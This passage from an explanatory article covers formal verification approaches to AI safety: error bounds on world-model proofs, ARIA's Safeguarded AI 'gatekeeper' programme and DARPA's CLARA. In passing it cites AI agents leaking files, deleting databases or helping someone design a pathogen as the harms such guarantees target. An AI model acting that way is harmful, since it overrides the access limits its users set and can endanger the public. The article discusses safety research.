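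A measured error would make the guarantee honest, though often weak. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of a leak within *n* steps is at most *p* in the model, and that at each step the model's probability for any outcome is within ε of the true one. Then

real chance of a leak ≤ *p* + *n*ε

If ε is 0.1% and the agent takes 100 steps, model error can add as much as ten percentage points to the bound, however small *p* is. For a chemical plant or a hospital, even an ε of 0.1% would be hard to establish.

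In narrow digital domains the error can be far smaller. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires a model of the world with only enough detail for the specification and the setting. Engineers designed the shared drive's permission system, and its code determines exactly who can open a file after each change. A model of that system could be close to exact, apart from bugs in the underlying software and hardware. It would support a proof that the agent never gives an outside account access to a labelled file, but not that no outsider ever learns what the file contains, because an employee might read it aloud on the phone.

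The critics do not reject this kind of work. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other AI safety research. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much of the harm AI could do would happen in systems that people can model this well. Most of the harm from an agent that leaks files or deletes databases happens in such systems, but when an AI system helps someone design a pathogen, the digital part might be a single text message that breaks no access rule.

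### The programmes testing these ideas

The most direct attempt to build guaranteed safe AI is the Safeguarded AI programme, funded by ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and led at first by Dalrymple. It set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. One group of teams would create a language for world models and specifications, a second would do the machine learning, and a third would apply the results. In April 2025 the University of Oxford reported that the programme had £59 million in funding and nine application teams (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). One Oxford project aimed to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. Another planned to use the PRISM model checker on AI systems that analyse business processes.

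ARIA has since cancelled the main phase of the programme's machine-learning work. It explained in November 2025 that frontier models were improving so quickly that it expected many of the capabilities the programme needed to arrive without a dedicated team (ARIA, 2025). Rosa and colleagues' results fit that expectation, at least for translating simple planning problems.

Nora Ammann, previously the programme's technical specialist, has succeeded Dalrymple as director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has expanded its work on the mathematical tools and now focuses its applications mainly on cybersecurity. ARIA also names microelectronics as a likely early target. Earlier calls for proposals mentioned energy networks and clinical trials, where a world model has to include weather, human behaviour or human bodies. Software and chips are closer to the narrow digital domains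 where proof is most likely to succeed. ARIA is taking applications for a small number of further projects in quarterly cycles, and the current cycle closes on 31 October 2026.

Dalrymple has become more cautious about the timetable. Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026), which summarises an interview he gave to *The Guardian*, reports his view that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time. He thinks the most realistic course for now is technical work to control and reduce harms.

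The US military research agency DARPA is trying a different design. Daigle (2026) reports in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* that the agency's CLARA programme invited proposals in February for systems that closely combine machine learning with automated reasoning, instead of attaching a reasoning tool to a finished language model. DARPA hopes people will be able to check such a system's conclusions through logical proofs.

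Success in cybersecurity or chip design would show that engineers can use AI to help specify and prove useful properties of complex digital systems. It would not address Dickson's objection, which concerns physical systems that nobody designed. A more relevant test of that objection would be an application like the power grid, in which researchers stated their world model's error in advance and then compared the guarantee with what happened.
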